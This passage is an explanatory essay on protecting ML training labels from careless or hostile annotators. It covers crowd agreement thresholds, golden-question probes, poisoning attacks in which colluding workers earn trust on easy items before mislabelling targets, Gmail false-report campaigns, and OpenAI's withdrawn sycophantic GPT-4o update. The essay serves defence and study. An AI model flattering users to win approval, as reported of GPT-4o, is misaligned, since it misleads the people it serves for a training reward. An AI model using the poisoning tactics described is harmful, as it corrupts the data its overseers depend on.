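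The last row is worrying because every filter in the table did worse than no filter at all against these users, whom Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls. Removing whole users caught 63% of the trolls' messages without discarding any valid ones, yet the error rose from 21% to 38%. This rise is hard to explain, since removing all of the trolls' messages would have cut the error to 5%. The researchers suggest that the filters did badly partly because nobody in the data labelled such messages correctly.

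The neighbour resembles a gaslight troll if he submits only terriers, but he is harder to find if he also labels other animals honestly. Suppose the model contradicts honest annotators 10% of the time. An honest annotator with 100 labels will have about 10 contradictions, but around 7% of honest annotators will have 15 or more by chance. A neighbour who mislabels five terriers and labels 95 other animals honestly would average 14 or 15. Any limit strict enough to catch him would also catch many honest people.

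Ju and colleagues also tried a softer method, which averages the evidence about a label with the evidence about the same user's other labels. Suppose the two count equally, and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.1 for a vet's photograph of a Sphynx. If the model gives the vet's other labels an average probability of 0.95, the combined score is 0.525, which might be high enough to keep the label. But the neighbour's "cat" label for his terrier would get the same score if the model also gave it 0.1 and his record were equally good.

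The softer method also did better than checking each message on its own on 527 real messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations. Three crowd workers judged each message, and a majority vote decided whether it was bad. This is the best direct evidence that bad behaviour clusters by user in a deployed system. But the users hadn't labelled anything, so the test measured how well the method found bad messages, not bad labels. The researchers also left open whether errors would build up or correct themselves over repeated rounds of training.

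### The price of strict acceptance

Qiu and colleagues asked five workers about each passage and kept the label only if at least four agreed, rather than comparing labels with stored models. About 73% of passages passed, so the system had to send out 42 passages to get 30 usable labels. The researchers call the rest "wasted requests" because the company pays for the answers but doesn't train on them.

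In one test, a single answer cost 12.5 cents, so five cost about 63 cents. Each accepted label cost 87 cents, about 40% more, because strict acceptance rules meant also paying for answers on rejected passages.

That extra cost brought some improvement in accuracy. The researchers collected five answers for each of 1,600 passages and trained models on the labels that met each of three agreement thresholds. Models did slightly better when four of the five workers had to agree than when three were enough, probably because fewer wrong labels got through. Requiring all five to agree also gave slightly worse results than requiring four, presumably because it left too little data.

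Qiu and colleagues sent 100 rejected passages back for up to two more rounds of five answers, and only three were eventually accepted. Recovering those three labels took about 990 extra answers, whereas an ordinary accepted label takes about seven answers. The acceptance rule was partly responsible, because agreement still had to reach 80% over all the answers. A passage on which three of the first five workers had agreed needed all of the next five to agree with them.

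The rejected passages were also about 15% longer than the accepted ones, and some were so badly written that they had no clear meaning. In another test, ten law students and ten crowd workers labelled the same 600 passages, and a label was accepted if at least eight of the ten people in a group agreed on it. The students' labels passed 83% of the time and the crowd workers' 81%. If carelessness were the main cause of disagreement, the students should have done much better. Most of the waste seems to come from the text, so a system that lowered an annotator's trust score after every disagreement would punish people for getting difficult passages.

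For the cat-flap company, this suggests asking more people only when a picture has a clear answer that the first annotator may have missed. Two more annotators can settle whether a Labrador is a dog, but they help less with a dark, blurred photograph. Agreement is also an imperfect guide to accuracy. When Qiu and colleagues showed workers ordinary paragraphs instead of passages chosen for the question, the acceptance rate was about the same (73% and 72%), but only 63% of single answers were correct, compared with 78%.

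### Whether probes measure reliability

Questions with known answers, often called golden questions, are a standard way to check crowd workers, and the IBM design uses them as vertical probes. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites research that found workers became more accurate when rewarded for answering such questions correctly. It also warns that workers who collude may defeat golden questions.

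Probes stop working once people recognise them. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) notes that a small pool of probes leads to repeated questions, which workers can flag. It also cites a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of probes should be about the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. An annotator who supplies 10,000 labels would get 100 probes. If the company has only 20 verified pictures, each would appear five times, and an attentive annotator would surely notice some of them.

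Probes can also be too easy to distinguish good annotators from poor ones. *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) analysed data from a crowdsourcing platform and found that good workers did much better than poor ones on harder tasks, but that the two groups differed very little on easy tasks. Suppose a careful annotator labels 98% of easy pictures correctly and a careless one labels 96% correctly. Ten easy probes would rarely tell them apart. On difficult pictures their rates might be 90% and 60%, so ten difficult probes would usually show which annotator was more careful.

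A company can most safely treat an answer as known when the question is easy. The 2025 paper on golden questions proposes choosing comparisons whose correct answer is highly certain. This protects honest workers from faulty test questions, but it may leave only questions that everyone gets right. Pictures that a vet has checked could be both difficult and reliable, though the vet's time costs money.

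Ju and colleagues themselves probed the crowd workers who judged the BlenderBot 3 messages by hiding one conversation with a known answer in each assignment. They discarded every annotation from workers who got it wrong. A worker who is right 90% of the time would fail such a test one time in ten. Discarding a batch is tolerable in a research project with three judges per message, but one failed probe is weak grounds for distrusting a worker permanently.

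Qiu and colleagues tried a simpler check. They asked workers whether they had paid close attention. Workers received full payment whatever they replied, so careless ones had no reason to lie. When a worker admitted to not having tried, the system discarded the answer and asked someone else. Of the discarded answers, 63% were wrong, so the check also removed some correct ones, although those may have been lucky guesses.

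Attention checks in surveys are also meant only to catch people who aren't reading. An answer generated by a language model would presumably pass many of them, since they mostly require following a written instruction. Passing would therefore show very little about whether a person had looked at the item. Neither Ju and colleagues nor Qiu and colleagues measured how often generated answers pass these checks.

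### Attackers who earn trust

A trust score based on agreement with other people has a further weakness when several annotators work together. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) tested two methods that estimate the right answers and each worker's reliability at the same time. One method starts with equal weights, averages everyone's ratings, gives more weight to workers whose ratings were close to the averages, and repeats until the results settle. A worker responsible for a tenth of the total squared distance from the averages gets a weight of the natural log of 10, or about 2.3, while one responsible for half gets about 0.7.

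In one experiment, 38 real workers had rated the emotion in 700 short texts on a scale from -100 to 100. The researchers added four simulated attackers, about 10% of the workforce, and chose 60 texts as targets. Each text had ten honest ratings and one malicious one. The attack changed the estimates for the targets by an average squared distance of 93.69. That corresponds to a typical change of about 10 points on the 200-point scale, which is a lot for one rating out of 11.

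The attackers did this by agreeing with the majority on targets where a false rating would have achieved little. When they made up 20% of workers, they got better reliability scores than the honest workers, so a company searching for attackers among its least trusted annotators would have looked in the wrong place. The test favored the attackers, who knew every honest rating and the method for combining them. With less information they did less damage, and false ratings chosen at random had only a slight effect.

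Fang and colleagues proposed two defences. The first sorts an item's ratings, splits them into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages, so a few extreme ratings can't move the result far. The second removes the workers whose absence would change the estimates most. Both reduced the damage. The second did better, but it requires the number of attackers as an input. It might also remove a vet who is the only annotator to recognise a Sphynx cat, because her answers change the result.

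Tahmasebian and colleagues compared eight ways of combining yes-or-no answers, including majority voting. One of them, Dawid–Skene, estimates how often each worker is right when the true answer is "yes" and how often when it is "no". When simulated attackers answered every question wrongly, this method was among the most robust, because it estimated that they were unreliable.

The result changed when the attackers lied only about chosen targets, which made up 20% of the product comparisons and 10% of the tweets. Dawid–Skene and a related method kept a high overall accuracy but did worst of all the methods on the targets, because they rated the attackers as reliable based on their answers to the other items. Overall accuracy rose as more attackers joined, since most of their answers were correct. The neighbour could have the same effect by labelling hundreds of tabbies and Great Danes correctly,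 and the company's reports would show steadily improving data.

A neural network and a version of majority voting that penalises workers for their answers on disputed items were less vulnerable to these targeted attacks. More answers per item also helped. The product comparisons, which had only three answers each, were more vulnerable than the tweets, which had 20. In an active-learning system, most items have only one answer.

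These studies count against the patent's discount for trusted annotators more than against trust scores in general. Under that discount, an attacker can earn enough trust on easy pictures and then use that trust to mislabel terriers. The separate risk and trust limits in some of IBM's claims would avoid this. Verified answers would also help, because the attackers in both studies built their reputations by agreeing with other workers. But the verified probes would have to include terriers.

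### False reports to Gmail

IBM's patent doesn't show that anyone has deployed the filter. Google has described attacks on a deployed system with a similar problem, Gmail's spam filter, which learns from users' reports of messages as "spam" or "not spam".

Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, says that advanced groups of spammers regularly reported large amounts of spam as legitimate, and that Google saw at least four large attempts to shift its classifier between late November 2017 and early 2018. These attacks were real, unlike the simulated ones in most experiments, but he doesn't say whether any of them worked.

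Bursztein recommends three defences. The first is to limit how much training data any user or small group can supply, or to give each further report from the same source less weight. The second is to run the new classifier and the previous one on the same traffic and see how much has changed. The third is to release a new classifier only if it correctly classifies a verified collection of attacks and normal messages.

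The second defence uses an old model as a reference, but only after training. The IBM filter could have flagged many of the false reports, because older classifiers would recognise the messages as spam. But it would also flag honest reports, such as one from someone who moves an invoice out of the spam folder.

This problem is routine in email. In *The War Against Spam*, a 2007 workshop paper on Google's methods, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain that users label only the classifier's mistakes. Nearly every honest report therefore contradicts the model that sorted the message, and a screen based on disagreement would throw away the most useful reports. Limits on each user are a better first defence here, although spammers can get around them with more accounts. Taylor and colleagues describe programs that created thousands of accounts, and Bursztein mentions a market for them.

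Labels can also be wrong because users don't report errors. Suppose a new kind of spam reaches 10,000 inboxes and 3,000 people report it. If the email provider treats the other 7,000 copies as legitimate because nobody reported them, most of its labels for this spam will be wrong, even if every report is accurate. Taylor and colleagues warn about this problem and say that Google chose its training messages carefully to reduce it. A cat-flap company would have the same problem if it assumed that every decision its users left uncorrected was right.

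### Honest ratings that misled ChatGPT's developer

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, then withdrew the update after users complained of sycophancy, meaning that the model flattered them and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, one of several changes that may have contributed. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", in the company's words (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

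OpenAI's explanation is about how much influence the ratings had, and it doesn't depend on any of them being false. No attacker was involved, and the ratings weren't mistakes in the ordinary sense, since a person who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may have liked it.

A filter that checked ratings one at a time would probably have missed the problem. If users approve of 80% of plain answers and 85% of flattering ones, no single thumbs-up for a flattering answer or thumbs-down for a plain one looks suspicious, but over millions of ratings the difference rewards flattery in training. An older reward model could help if it scored flattering answers low, because the company could then look for a steady gap between the model's scores and the users' ratings. This check requires averaging over many labels, which the IBM formula doesn't do.

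Comparing the old and new versions of GPT-4o could have revealed the new version's sycophancy before release, if someone had measured flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI's offline tests missed the problem and that its testers had no explicit instructions to look for it, though some said the model seemed slightly off. OpenAI released the new version anyway, partly because it had done well in A/B tests with a small group of users. Those tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass.
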